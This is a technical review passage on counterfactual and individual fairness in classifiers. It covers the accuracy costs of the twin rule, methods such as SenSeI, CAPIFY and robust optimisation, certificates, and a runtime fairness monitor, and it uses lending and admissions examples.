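Squared loss rises by the same amount in both cases, but accuracy falls by ten percentage points in the first and not at all in the second. With repayment chances of 0.9 and 0.7, the best guess is that everyone repays, with or without the rule. A small excess risk therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss of accuracy, and a lender should check the measure it cares about.

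Accuracy falls less overall when the groups differ in size, but most of the drop comes from predictions for the smaller group. If men are 90 percent of applicants and have the 0.6 chance, the fair prediction is 0.58 and squared loss rises by 0.0036. The prediction is off by 0.02 for men and 0.18 for women, so predictions for women account for 90 percent of the rise.

### Why the two costs don't add up

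The causal model of education and income shows how the two halves of the rule interact. Suppose an applicant repays exactly when education plus income is at least 2, so the original cutoff makes no mistakes. If the lender only had to treat people alike when they are similar by the raw distance, a ramp one point long and centred on 2 would get about 2.6 percent of applicants wrong.

The twin rule reduces accuracy much more. When the corrected score is between −2 and 2, as it is for about 47 percent of people, the male twin repays and the female twin doesn't. The lender must give both twins the same chance, and whatever chance it chooses, it will be wrong for half of these people on average, or about 24 percent of all applicants.

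The lender can then satisfy the Lipschitz condition under the causal fair distance without losing any more accuracy. With L = 1, the three-point ramp on the corrected score fits inside the four-point range where every chance of approval produces the same error. Adding the accuracy lost when each half is imposed alone would therefore overstate the total loss.

### Correcting an existing model

Zhou and colleagues also use their formula to correct existing models. The lender computes an applicant's twin, runs both records through its model and averages the two predictions. If the twins are correct, the average satisfies the twin rule for any model, although only an accurate model gives the lowest loss. This plug-in method needs no retraining, so a lender could apply it to a model it bought from another company.

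In theory, the method is no more accurate than the best predictor that uses only the background values, because the average outcome of people who share those values is the same weighted average. Any advantage must come from learning better from limited data.

Errors in estimating twins weaken the guarantee. Suppose every estimated twin is within ε of the true one, and the model's prediction changes by at most L per unit of distance between records. Zhou and colleagues prove that the average gap between the corrected predictions for a person and their true twin is then at most Lε. For example, if a prediction changes by at most 0.2 per unit of income, and the estimated twins' incomes are off by at most 0.1, the average gap is at most 0.02.

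Smooth models therefore tolerate small errors about twins, but the bound doesn't apply to a cutoff, which has no finite L. Even a smooth model can't make up for a badly wrong causal model. In the doubled-talent example, one woman's estimated twin was off by two units of education. If all errors were that large, the same smooth model could produce gaps of up to 0.4.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which being in group 1 adds one unit to a feature X. With equal groups, the unavoidable rise in squared error under their formula is 0.25 when the outcome depends on X and 10.75 when it depends on X³, compared with an error of 1 from noise alone. The rise depends on how much twins' outcomes differ, which can be much more than their features differ.

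They compared the plug-in method with a predictor based on background values and with one that averages the twins' records instead of their predictions. Given the true twins, all three satisfied the twin rule, and the plug-in method had the lowest prediction error. One likely reason is that averaging two noisy predictions cancels some of the noise. The plug-in method also did best when they added random errors to the twins and background values. When the added error was nearly constant, the other two methods were fairer but less accurate. A constant error in the background values affects a person and their twin equally, so a predictor that uses only those values still treats them alike.

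In a more realistic test, the team fitted a generative model to the law-school survey and used it to simulate students, each with a known twin of the other gender. The methods had to estimate the twins. Estimated records can differ from anything in the training data, so the team added each estimated twin to that data with the original student's outcome. With this change, the plug-in method had lower prediction error and was fairer than both rivals. A test on simulated census records gave similar results. The published plots have no error bars, so it is hard to tell how reliable the smaller differences are.

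### Matching ranks at each level of ability

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) allow chance to affect a person's record. In their example, a model predicts students' grades. Gender doesn't affect a student's ability, but homework depends on gender, ability and luck, such as having a distracting neighbour. They assume that an analyst can work out each student's ability from the record.

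In the paper, published in May 2026, a student's counterfactual twin has the same ability, a different gender and newly drawn luck. Luck is also redrawn for the student's actual gender, so the rule compares two distributions of predictions. The paper proves that this version of the twin rule is equivalent to group parity at each level of ability, which means that among students of the same ability, predictions must have the same distribution for men and women.

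This requirement is weaker than giving the same prediction to a student and a twin with the same luck. A model could meet it while favouring lucky women and unlucky men of the same ability, as long as the two distributions matched.

The most accurate predictor that satisfies the weaker rule is

f₀(x, s) = Σ w_s′ · Q_v,s′(F_v,s(f(x, s))), summed over all groups s′.

Here f is the best unconstrained predictor, s is the person's group, v is their ability and w_s′ is the share of people in group s′. F_v,s converts the prediction into a rank among people of the same group and ability. Q_v,s′ gives the prediction at that rank in group s′.

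Suppose a woman's predicted grade is 12, which puts her at the 70th percentile among women of her ability. The man at the 70th percentile among men of that ability has a predicted grade of 14. If the groups are equal in size, both get 13. This is the same averaging as before, with a person of equal rank in place of the twin. If luck raises results in both groups, people of equal rank had equal luck, so the formula also treats strict twins alike.

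The name comes from optimal transport, the mathematics behind the earthmover distance. The formula moves both groups' predictions to a common distribution with the least total squared movement. If every gap were 2 grade points, the extra squared error would be 1, the same as in Zhou and colleagues' formula.

Few students have exactly the same ability, so Generali Lince and colleagues divide ability into bands and match ranks within each band. Narrower bands group students more precisely but contain fewer people. With the best band width, the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of records, so halving it takes about eight times as many records. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can approach the optimal fair predictor at a faster rate, so limited data cause unavoidable error in addition to the excess risk.

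The guarantee is also loose at realistic sample sizes. With two groups, if the share of people below any given prediction changes by at most one percentage point per percentile of ability, the published constants give a bound below the largest possible unfairness only when there are more than about 2.6 million records. The method can work well with fewer records, but this needs to be tested.

A lender or school may accept some unfairness in return for accuracy. If it wants to keep a fraction α of the original unfairness, the best predictor is

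√α · f + (1 − √α) · f₀.

With α = 0.25, this is halfway between the two predictors. The woman gets 12.5 and the man 13.5, so the gap halves. Unfairness, which the paper measures in squared units, falls by 75 percent, while the loss of accuracy is only a quarter of what full fairness would require. The first steps towards fairness therefore reduce accuracy less than the last ones.

A test on artificial data agreed closely with the theory. The feature that determined the outcome rose with ability in one group and fell with it in the other. The theory predicted that the typical error under the rule would be 100 times that of an almost perfect unconstrained model, and the team measured 101 times. Using ability alone gave 111 times the error because it ignored luck. A method that equalised the groups' overall distributions gave 85 times the error but left a quarter of the unfairness.

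The team also predicted first-year grades for students in the law-school survey, with race as the protected attribute. They estimated ability once with a causal model and once with a neural network. The table shows each method's error and unfairness relative to an unconstrained model.

| Method | Error, causal model | Unfairness, causal model | Error, neural network | Unfairness, neural network |
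|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 1.003 | 0.40 |
| Overall group parity | 1.052 | 0.088 | 1.024 | 16.6 |
| Rank matching by ability | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 1.002 | 0.20 |

Rank matching raised the error by 5.4 percent with one estimate of ability and 0.2 percent with the other, so the measured loss of accuracy depends heavily on the causal assumptions. We can't use the unfairness figures to tell which estimate is better, because they rely on the same estimates.

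### When the recorded outcomes are biased

Each of these drops in accuracy is calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct and representative. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, argue that the apparent drop can come from biased data. Suppose half of all men and half of all women would repay, but the lender is missing the records of a third of the men's defaults and a third of the women's repayments. In the remaining files, 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women repay. On those files, a fair prediction of 0.5 for everyone raises squared loss from 0.24 to 0.25. Among all borrowers, however, the fair prediction has a loss of 0.25, while the unconstrained predictions of 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women have a loss of 0.26.

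Anthis and Veitch prove that, in two situations, the best twin-fair predictor on the biased data is also the best of all predictors for the unbiased population.

- Selection on the label: the outcome and the protected attribute affect who is in the data, as in the example of the lost files. The overall share of each outcome must be the same in both populations.
- Selection on predictors: the other features and the protected attribute affect who is in the data. For example, a bank may have records only of the people who chose to become its customers.

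The link between group and outcome must also be "purely spurious", meaning that once we know a person's group, only features that the group doesn't affect may improve our prediction of the outcome. Clara's lender wouldn't meet this condition if education and income help to predict repayment, because gender affects both. The lower repayment rate among women would then be real, and the lender would lose accuracy by ignoring it.

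The theorem doesn't cover measurement error, where the recorded outcomes are wrong. For example, if police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution, reoffending data measure prosecutions instead of crimes. This is a serious gap because many people mean wrong records when they talk about biased labels.

Anthis and Veitch tested all three kinds of bias by adding an artificial protected attribute to the Adult census records. The table shows accuracy in percent.

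| Type of bias | Unconstrained, biased data | Twin-fair, biased data | Unconstrained, unbiased data | Twin-fair, unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 82.8 | 77.0 | 80.3 | 82.0 |
| Selection on the label | 87.7 | 86.1 | 85.7 | 86.6 |
| Selection on predictors | 86.6 | 86.6 | 87.0 | 87.0 |

In the first two cases, the twin-fair predictor was less accurate on the biased data but more accurate on the unbiased data. With measurement error, it was still almost five points less accurate than a predictor trained on unbiased data. In the third case, the twin-fair predictor had no noticeable loss of accuracy.

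The fair predictor in this test averages a model's predictions for the same record with the attribute set to each value. It resembles Zhou and colleagues' formula but flips the attribute, which is safe only if the link is purely spurious.

### Whether everyone could end up worse off

Even with perfect data, the twin rule might lead to decisions that nobody wants. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, consider a college with limited places. Its policymakers want students who will graduate, and they either welcome more students from an underrepresented group or are neutral about it. The paper proves that, for almost every distribution of applicants and their possible twins, any policy that obeys the twin rule has an alternative that all the policymakers would prefer. The path-specific version has the same problem.

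In the paper's main example, the college sees only race and a test score, and the rule forces it to admit everyone with the same probability. The rule requires the applicant with the highest chance of admission to have the same chance as the average of their possible twins. No twin can have a higher chance, so every twin must have that same chance. If the twin could have any test score, the possible twins include everyone in the other group, so that whole group has the same chance. The remaining applicants all have their twins in that group, so their chance must be the same too.

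Suppose 100 people, half of them from a minority, apply for 50 places at a college. The majority has 30 strong applicants and the minority has 20. Strong applicants have a 90 percent chance of graduating and everyone else has a 30 percent chance. A lottery would admit 25 minority students and produce 30 graduates on average. The college could instead admit all 20 strong minority applicants, six weaker ones and 24 strong majority applicants. It would then have 26 minority students and about 41 graduates.

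The lottery result depends on uncertainty about the twins' scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that if race changed every score by the same amount, the college could use cutoffs that differ by that amount. The lender's corrected cutoff works this way. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such fixed shifts to be rare, which is plausible for test scores, but causal models often assume fixed shifts.

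How much accuracy the college loses also depends on what it knows about applicants. Under the same theorem, decisions can depend on anything that race doesn't affect. If the college could work out each applicant's ability, and race had no effect on ability, it could admit students by ability. But if age were the only recorded feature that race didn't affect, the college would have to admit students by age alone, which is hardly better than choosing them at random.

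Silva's distinction between predictions and decisions suggests a partial reply. The original twin rule was not meant to govern the allocation of scarce places. A college can make twin-fair predictions of success, then add other aims, such as a minimum intake from a certain background, when it chooses students. A theorem about decisions then doesn't apply to the rule, but the rule also protects people less. Clara's complaint is about the lender's decision, and a fair prediction doesn't help her if a later step treats her and her twin differently.

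A stronger reply is that whether one policy is better than another depends on what people care about. The people in the example care about graduation and diversity, but not about whether a particular applicant would have got in with a different race. Someone who cares enough about that could prefer the fair policy. The theorem therefore shows that the rule can lead to worse results by other standards, which matters a great deal when the rule leads to a lottery, but it doesn't show that everyone must reject the rule.

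Nilforoshan and colleagues would choose the policy with the best expected consequences and make any preference for diversity part of the goal. They accept that this requires difficult estimates of the effects of decisions and a way to find out what people value.

### Stable predictions tend to be more accurate

Antonucci, Rossetto and Duvnjak (2025), in *On the Correlation Between Individual Fairness and Predictive Accuracy in Probabilistic Models*, suggest that the trade-off may matter for only some people. They trained Bayesian networks, which model the statistical links between features, on fourteen datasets. For each person, they tried every combination of the private features, such as sex and race, and recorded the largest change in the predicted probability.

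Accuracy fell as predictions became more sensitive to these changes. On eight datasets, the trained networks did not use the private features, so no prediction changed. The team then forced those networks to link every feature to the outcome, and the same pattern appeared, though less clearly where predictions were already poor.

This is a correlation across people, so it doesn't show that making a model fairer would make it more accurate. One likely explanation is that predictions near 50 percent are the easiest to change and the most often wrong. In a logistic model, for example, a change that moves one prediction from 50 to 62 percent would move another from 95 to only 97 percent. The test also flips attributes instead of using counterfactual twins.

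Antonucci and colleagues propose using an ordinary model for people with stable predictions and a fairness-constrained one for everyone else. Switching models at a threshold could create a new jump in predictions between similar people. Zhou and colleagues' averaging avoids that switch and already leaves a prediction unchanged when a person and their twin receive the same one.

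## Training and checking classifiers under the rule

Averaging the predictions for a person and their twin, as Zhou and colleagues propose, would settle Clara's complaint, but predictions could still jump between similar people such as Adam and Ben. Other researchers have tried to train classifiers to follow both halves of the rule. Ordinary training adjusts a classifier until its average loss on past applicants is low. Training under the rule also searches near each past applicant for the similar person on whom the classifier does worst, and lowers the loss on that person.

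### Training against the worst neighbour

The method comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that make a classifier fail, such as a photograph with a few altered pixels. For each person v with outcome y, training minimises the average of

max ℓ(h(w), y) over all w in the neighbourhood of v,

where ℓ is the loss. A neighbourhood of slightly altered records gives robustness to small changes. One that includes twins also covers the twin rule.

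Suppose the lender uses a logistic classifier that gives a 50 percent chance of approval when education and income add up to 2. Adam's total is 2 and he repaid his loan, so the log loss on his record, in natural logarithms, is 0.69. His twin's total is −2, which gives a 1.8 percent chance of approval and a loss of 4.02. The highest loss within a causal fair distance of 0.05 from Adam is 4.17, for a slightly less educated version of that twin. Ordinary training counts only the 0.69, so it does little to change how the classifier treats women with records like Clara's.

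The method labels every neighbour with Adam's own outcome. That is reasonable for somebody 0.05 away from him, but his twin has a much lower income and might have defaulted. If so, training pushes the classifier to approve people who won't repay, which is an unavoidable drawback of the twin rule.

### A budget for distance

*SENSEI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2021) penalises differences in treatment instead of losses, so a person's outcome plays no part in the penalty. The penalty, R(h), is the largest average difference in treatment that can result from replacing everyone in the population with a counterpart. The average distance between people and their counterparts must be at most ε.

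Because the budget is an average, a few people can use most of it. For example, the cutoff might be a credit score of 650, with 20 percent of applicants spread evenly between 600 and 700 and 100 points equal to one unit of distance. With ε = 0.05, only 2 percent of applicants are within 5 points of the cutoff and so have a close neighbour with the opposite decision. But everyone between 600 and 700 could move just across the cutoff while everyone else stays put. This fifth of applicants would move 0.25 on average, which uses exactly the budget of 0.05. R(h) is therefore 0.20, ten times the 2 percent with such a neighbour.

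A classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L has an R(h) of at most Lε. In the other direction, Yurochkin and Sun prove only that if R(h) is at most δ, then at most δ/τ of the population has somebody within ε whose treatment differs by τ or more. An R(h) of 0.02, for example, still allows 20 percent of people to have a neighbour whose chance of a loan differs by 10 percentage points.

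The training method, SenSeI, minimises the prediction loss plus ρ times R(h), where ρ sets the weight on fairness. Searching through every possible replacement of a population is infeasible, so SenSeI uses a duality theorem to replace the distance budget with a penalty λ per unit of distance. A computer can then look for each person's counterpart separately. Each round of training has four steps.

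1. Draw a small batch of people from the records.
2. For each person, search for the counterpart with the largest difference in treatment minus λ times the distance.
3. Raise λ if the counterparts are more than ε away on average, and lower it if they are closer.
4. Adjust the classifier to reduce the prediction loss plus ρ times the differences in treatment.

Yurochkin and Sun tested SenSeI on three tasks. The first was recognising abuse in online comments, where they swapped identity words such as "gay" and "straight". The second was identifying people's occupations from 400,000 short biographies, where they swapped male and female pronouns. The third was predicting income in the Adult census records. Consistency is the percentage of people or comments for which the classifier's answer stayed the same after the swap.

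| Task and swap | Balanced accuracy, ordinary | Balanced accuracy, SenSeI | Consistency, ordinary | Consistency, SenSeI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, identity words | 80.7 | 79.1 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Biographies, pronouns | 84.2 | 84.3 | 94.2 | 97.7 |
| Adult, gender and race | 82.9 | 76.8 | 86.5 | 96.3 |

In the biographies, enforcing fairness did not reduce accuracy, probably because pronouns add little to what a biography already says about somebody's job. On the comments, SenSeI's consistency was one point higher than the 76.3 percent reached by a simpler method that swaps words at random during training. That gap is much smaller than the variation between runs, so SenSeI's search for the worst counterpart may have added little. All three tests also work by flipping an attribute, so a lender could pass them without changing how it treats Clara.

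### The three penalties in CAPIFY

Ehyaei and colleagues included counterfactual twins in training in their 2023 paper on CAPI fairness. They first tried searching directly for the worst person in the causal neighbourhood. With this method, the unfair area on the Adult records was 23 percent, compared with 21 percent under ordinary training. Their main method, CAPIFY, replaces the search with three penalties.

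The derivation starts from the shape of the neighbourhood, which is a small ball around the person and another around each twin. The worst loss in the neighbourhood is therefore the worst loss in any of these balls. Inside a ball, the loss at a nearby point is roughly the loss at the centre plus the slope times the size of the change. What remains is the departure from a straight line. CAPIFY adds all three parts to the ordinary loss:

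μ₁ · (loss at the worst twin) + μ₂ · (departure from linearity) + μ₃ · (local slope).

For the logistic lender and Adam, the first part of the penalty is 4.02. The slope is 1.5, because one unit of U_E changes the total by three points and each point changes the loss by half a unit at Adam's position. A change of 0.05 in U_E raises the loss by about 0.075, and the departure from linearity adds only 0.003. Nearly all of Adam's penalty therefore comes from the twin. If the lender subtracted four points from men's totals and moved the midpoint to −2, Adam and his twin would both have a loss of 0.69, but the other two parts would stay the same.

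CAPIFY departs from its derivation in two ways. First, it measures the slope and the departure from linearity only at the person's own record, although the worst twin may lie on a steeper part of the curve. Second, the derivation multiplies the slope by the radius, but the team set all three weights to 1. At a radius of 0.05, this makes the penalty on the slope 20 times as heavy as in the derivation.

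The table shows accuracy and the unfair area at a radius of 0.05, in percent, averaged over 100 random seeds. In the semi-synthetic loan data, invented equations produce realistic features such as age, income and savings.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, CAPIFY | Unfair area, ordinary | Unfair area, CAPIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80 | 78 | 21 | 7 |
| COMPAS | 68 | 63 | 21 | 6 |
| Loan, semi-synthetic | 85 | 70 | 35 | 22 |
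| Synthetic, independent features | 72 | 72 | 5 | 4 |
| Synthetic, linear | 68 | 62 | 44 | 19 |
| Synthetic, nonlinear | 71 | 45 | 57 | 38 |

On the Adult records, CAPIFY reduced the unfair area by two thirds and lowered accuracy by two points. Almost all the improvement came from a drop in the share of people whose twin got a different answer, from 18 to 3 percent. The share affected by small changes with sex held fixed rose from 4 to 5 percent.

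In the nonlinear case, CAPIFY did worse on both measures in the table than a classifier that always gave the more common answer would. Such a classifier would be right at least 50 percent of the time and have no unfair area. CAPIFY's predictions did still have some relation to the outcomes.

### Why the cost varies so much

Part of the variation comes from how much the outcome depends on the protected attribute. Where the attribute affected no other features, twins differed only in the attribute itself, and CAPIFY had almost nothing to correct. In the loan equations, gender affects education, income, loan size and loan duration, and it also affects savings through income. Most of what predicts repayment therefore differs between twins.

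The linear data make it possible to separate the accuracy lost to the rule from the accuracy lost to the method. In these data, the two ordinary features add up to S + U₂, where S is the protected attribute and U₂ a background value, and the chance of a positive outcome is a logistic function of that sum. The best classifier is right about 70.5 percent of the time, and the best one that treats twins alike about 68.4 percent, so the twin rule need only lower accuracy by about two points. CAPIFY lost six points, and 15 percent of people still got a different answer from their twin.

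The nonlinear equations are harder because no fixed correction works for everybody. Switching the protected attribute from 0 to 1 lowers the second feature by 7 for a person whose first background value is 1, but raises it by 1 for a person whose value is −1. A classifier has to learn a different adjustment for each person, but the heavy penalty on steepness discourages it from changing its answer quickly from one person to the next. Ehyaei and colleagues also trained every classifier for only ten passes through the data and did not tune the weights to each dataset, so the worst results may be due more to these settings than to the rule.

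The figures for real data depend on causal models that the team assumed. In the Adult model, sex, age, country and marital status have no causes, and each affects education and weekly hours. Someone who believes that sex affects marital status would add an arrow between them and get different twins. In the COMPAS model, sex affects only the number of prior offences. The linear equations in the team's later paper add a fixed amount for sex. If being a man added half an offence, a man with no prior offences would have a female twin with minus half an offence. An unfair area of 6 percent means few people have a neighbour who gets a different decision under this model, and another plausible model could give a very different figure for the same classifier.

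### When nobody can write down the equations

In *Bridging Causality*, Ehyaei and colleagues adapt the method for cases without a causal model. Their version, ECAPIFY, finds approximate twins using a learned distance. For Adam, it would look for a woman's record at a learned distance of almost zero from his. It adds up the same three kinds of penalty at each estimated twin and counts only the largest total. Unlike CAPIFY, it therefore measures slope and departure from linearity at the twins too.

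At a radius of 0.01, ECAPIFY reduced the unfair area about as much as CAPIFY, which Ehyaei and colleagues treat as the benchmark because it uses the equations. However, the learned distance came from the same causal models that the team used to measure unfairness. The experiment shows that a classifier can do without the equations if somebody supplies accurate judgements of similarity, but a lender that has only its own files has neither the equations nor those judgements.

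### The worst nearby population

In work posted in 2025, Ehyaei and colleagues use distributionally robust optimisation to look for the worst case around the whole population, rather than around each person as CAPIFY does. They consider every population within an earthmover distance δ of the recorded one, measuring the distance between people with a causal fair distance and leaving outcomes unchanged. They aim for a classifier whose average loss is low even in the worst of these populations, which together form the ambiguity set.

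With δ = 0.05, everyone may move by 0.05, or one person in twenty may move by 1. Replacing people with their twins adds nothing to the distance moved, because twins are at distance zero. The ambiguity set therefore includes a population in which every man is replaced by his female twin, however small δ is.

A duality theorem again replaces the search over populations, this time with a search over a single number, a penalty per unit of distance. For each person, we subtract the penalty times the distance from the loss at every twin and every change in background values, and keep the largest result. We then average these results over people and add the penalty times δ. The smallest total over all penalties is exactly the worst-case average loss.

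If the causal model and the score are both linear, even the search for each person becomes unnecessary. For common losses, including the logistic loss, the worst case is

average loss at the worst twin + δ · K · ‖w‖\*.

K is the steepest slope of the loss, which is 1 for the logistic loss. The vector w contains the score's weights on the background values, excluding the protected attribute. The last factor is the dual norm of w, the largest possible change in the score over one unit of distance.

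The lender's score is 4G + 3U_E + U_I in terms of background values, so w is (3, 1). When distance is the sum of the differences in U_E and U_I, the dual norm is the larger of the two weights, 3, because changing U_E moves the score most per unit of distance. An analyst who ignored the causal model would use the weights on education and income, both 1, and would underestimate the largest effect of a small change by a factor of three.

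Hinge loss, another common choice, shows how the two parts combine. For somebody who repaid, it is 1 + cutoff − score, or zero if that is negative. Adam is exactly at the cutoff, so his loss is 1, but his twin is four points below it and has a loss of 5. If Adam's were the only record, the worst-case loss at δ = 0.05 would be 5 + 0.05 × 3 = 5.15. Correcting the score for gender removes the twin's four-point shortfall and lowers the worst-case loss to 1.15. The 0.15 remains because the score still changes by three points for each unit of U_E.

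The theorem also covers protected attributes with an unlimited range of values. If a score depends at all on such an attribute, its worst-case loss could be unlimited, so the weights must cancel the attribute's effect completely, as −4, 1 and 1 do for the lender. For nonlinear models, Ehyaei and colleagues give an approximation whose error shrinks with the square of δ.

They tested the method with logistic regression, again over 100 seeds. "Twins" is the percentage of people whose counterfactual twin gets a different answer, and the unfair area uses a radius of 0.05.

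| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Unfair area, ordinary | Unfair area, robust | Twins, ordinary | Twins, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 79 | 73 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| COMPAS | 68 | 66 | 26 | 5 | 22 | 1 |
| Synthetic, linear | 69 | 66 | 40 | 4 | 38 | 3 |

The linear dataset uses the same equations as the CAPIFY experiment. On this dataset, the robust method lost three points, close to the minimum of about two, and removed nearly all the unfairness between twins. CAPIFY lost twice as much and removed far less. When the linear assumptions hold, the exact formula is clearly the better choice.

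On the Adult records, the method lowered accuracy by six points and the unfair area by only one. Unless the team's preparation of the data changed the balance of incomes, predicting a low income for everyone would have been at least as accurate. The ordinary logistic regression already had an unfair area of only 5 percent, against 21 percent for the ordinary neural network in the earlier experiment, and was only one point less accurate. If the two experiments are comparable, replacing the network with a simpler model reduced the unfair area on these records more than CAPIFY did, and lost less accuracy. The same replacement didn't help on COMPAS, where the unfair area was 26 percent with logistic regression and 21 percent with the network.

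A worst-case population can also be one that could hardly exist, and guarding against it reduces accuracy unnecessarily. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) narrows the ambiguity set to populations that follow the same structural equations and differ only in their background variables.

### How many records the robust method needs

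A lender has a limited number of records and at best an estimate of the causal fair distance. Ehyaei and colleagues bound how much worse its classifier can be, in worst-case loss, than the best classifier for the true population and distance. With N records, the gap is at most

N^(−1/2) · [c₀ + c₁δ^(1−p) + c₂δ^(1−p)N^(1/2−η) + c₃√(log(2/t))]

with probability at least 1 − 2t. The exponent p determines how distances count towards the budget, and p = 1 gives the plain average used above. The constant c₀ depends on the complexity of the classifiers, and c₃ on the largest possible loss. The third term comes from errors in the estimated distance, which the theorem assumes shrink at least as fast as N^(−η).

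If the estimated distance improves quickly, the lender needs four times as many records to halve the bound. If η is 0.25, halving the third term takes 16 times as many records. The constants are also large. With p = 1, a largest distance of 1 and a loss that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, c₁ is 96. Its term alone exceeds 1 until the lender has 9,216 records, and reducing it to 0.05 takes almost 3.7 million.

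The theorem assumes that the estimated distance approaches the true one, which recorded data alone can't ensure. Ehyaei and colleagues present it as a way to use the method without knowing the causal model, but if the lender's estimate converges on the wrong twins, adding records will make the classifier more consistent in treating the wrong people alike.

### What a low penalty proves

A penalty discourages unfairness during training but doesn't rule it out. Ehyaei and colleagues acknowledge that CAPIFY doesn't guarantee that the finished classifier is individually fair. Training balances the penalty against accuracy, so the classifier may keep some unfair decisions if they improve accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty is also an average over past applicants, and it can be low even when the gap for one new applicant is large.

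SenSeI offers a partial remedy. Yurochkin and Sun prove that, given enough records, the penalty measured on them is close to its value in the whole population, so a lender can use the penalty after training to decide whether the classifier is fair enough. But the margin of error is large. If distances and differences in treatment are both at most 1, and the budget ε is 0.05, one part of the margin is 960 divided by the square root of the number of records. Since the penalty itself can't exceed 1, the theorem is uninformative unless there are more than 921,600 records. Also, in a neural network, the search for the worst counterpart can stop before finding it, which makes the measured penalty too low.

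### Certificates for individual people

A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer to everybody in a person's neighbourhood. For a linear score, a lender can compute it by hand. Dina's total is 3, one point above the original cutoff, and a unit of distance changes the total by at most three points. Everyone within a third of a unit of Dina therefore gets a loan. Her male twin's total is 7, so his certificate extends further. Under the corrected cutoff, Dina is five points above the line, and her certificate extends to 1.67 units.

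In a neural network, the effect of changing an input depends on the starting input, so the proof has to cover the whole neighbourhood. Ehyaei and colleagues cite Benussi and colleagues (2022), who certify the epsilon-delta condition for simple feed-forward networks. Size is the main obstacle. According to *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025), verification usually fails for networks with more than 1,000 neurons. The CAPIFY networks, with three layers of 100, are below that limit, but the networks that Yurochkin and Sun trained on comments and biographies exceed it, with 2,000 hidden units on top of a language model.

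According to Ehyaei and colleagues, Ruoss and colleagues used a different method in 2020. They convert each record into a learned representation that hardly changes when the record is altered in specified ways, and enforce this with mixed-integer linear programming, an exact form of optimisation. If everyone similar to Dina ends up in one small region of the representation, whoever builds the classifier only has to prove that it gives the same answer throughout that region.

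A certificate covers only the changes someone specified. If those changes are attribute flips, the lender could get a valid certificate for every applicant and still refuse Clara. By the halving argument, no useful yes-or-no classifier can get a certificate for everybody.

### Watching decisions as they are made

Clemont, a monitor built by Gupta and colleagues, checks decisions after the classifier has made them. It stores every past case and searches them when a new decision arrives. If it finds earlier people within a fixed distance who got a different decision, it raises an alarm and lists them so that a human reviewer can compare the cases. If the lender approves Adam on Monday and refuses Ben on Tuesday, the monitor raises an alarm on Tuesday and lists Adam.

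The monitor needs only records and decisions, so it works equally well for a simple formula and a huge network. It also ignores unfairness that never reaches a real applicant. Any alarm proves that the classifier breaks the epsilon-delta condition, but the absence of alarms is much weaker evidence that the classifier satisfies it, since two people who would trigger one may not have applied yet.

Speed is the main technical problem, because the list of past cases keeps growing. Comparing each new person with every past case takes time proportional to the number of cases times the number of features. Gupta and colleagues offer several faster methods.

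- Periodic indexing sorts older cases into a structure that a computer can search quickly. The monitor checks recent cases one by one and rebuilds the index after a set number of new arrivals.
- A grid method divides each feature into intervals as wide as the permitted distance. The monitor first checks whether anybody has appeared in the same or an adjacent cell, and calculates exact distances only for the people it finds there.
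- Parallel search splits the features into groups, searches each group on a separate processor and keeps the people who are close in every group.

The grid and parallel methods work only if the distance between two people is their largest difference in any single feature. The lender adds up the differences, so it would have to change how it measures distance or use another method.

In the largest test, with images of about 150,500 features and a classifier of more than 350 million parameters, the monitor took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision. All the other benchmark tests ran on laptops with 8 gigabytes of memory. The standard fairness datasets are small enough that checking every past case was the fastest method. A test of long-term performance used 10.5 million physics records with artificial decisions. The grid method was fastest when there were few features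 and the permitted distance was large, while checking every past case remained reasonably fast throughout.

The monitors found violations in almost all the tests, except a few on individual fairness. Classifiers trained with fair or robust methods had clearly fewer violations than ordinary ones, but often still had many. This supports using a monitor together with fair training, because the training reduces violations but does not identify the people affected by those that remain.

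A lender that uses lotteries would have to give the monitor each applicant's chance of approval. If the monitor received only the results, it would raise an alarm whenever two similar people got different ones. A lender with a fixed cutoff would keep getting alarms about applicants near the cutoff, even after correcting the score for gender, and would need to decide in advance which alarms to review.

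With the raw distance, the monitor would catch only Ben's case, but a causal fair distance would let it catch Clara's refusal too. Gupta and colleagues already do something similar with images, where a second model first converts each picture into a description of its content and the monitor compares the descriptions. A lender could replace that second model with a causal model or a learned distance.

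Even then, somebody like Adam has to apply. In the lender's model, only about one applicant in 18,600 is an approved man whose two background values are both within 0.05 of Clara's. With two more independent background values, and Clara at the average for each, that would fall to about one in 12 million. A lender can compute Clara's twin and run its own classifier on the twin instead of waiting for such an applicant. A regulator who sees only the records and decisions can't do that.
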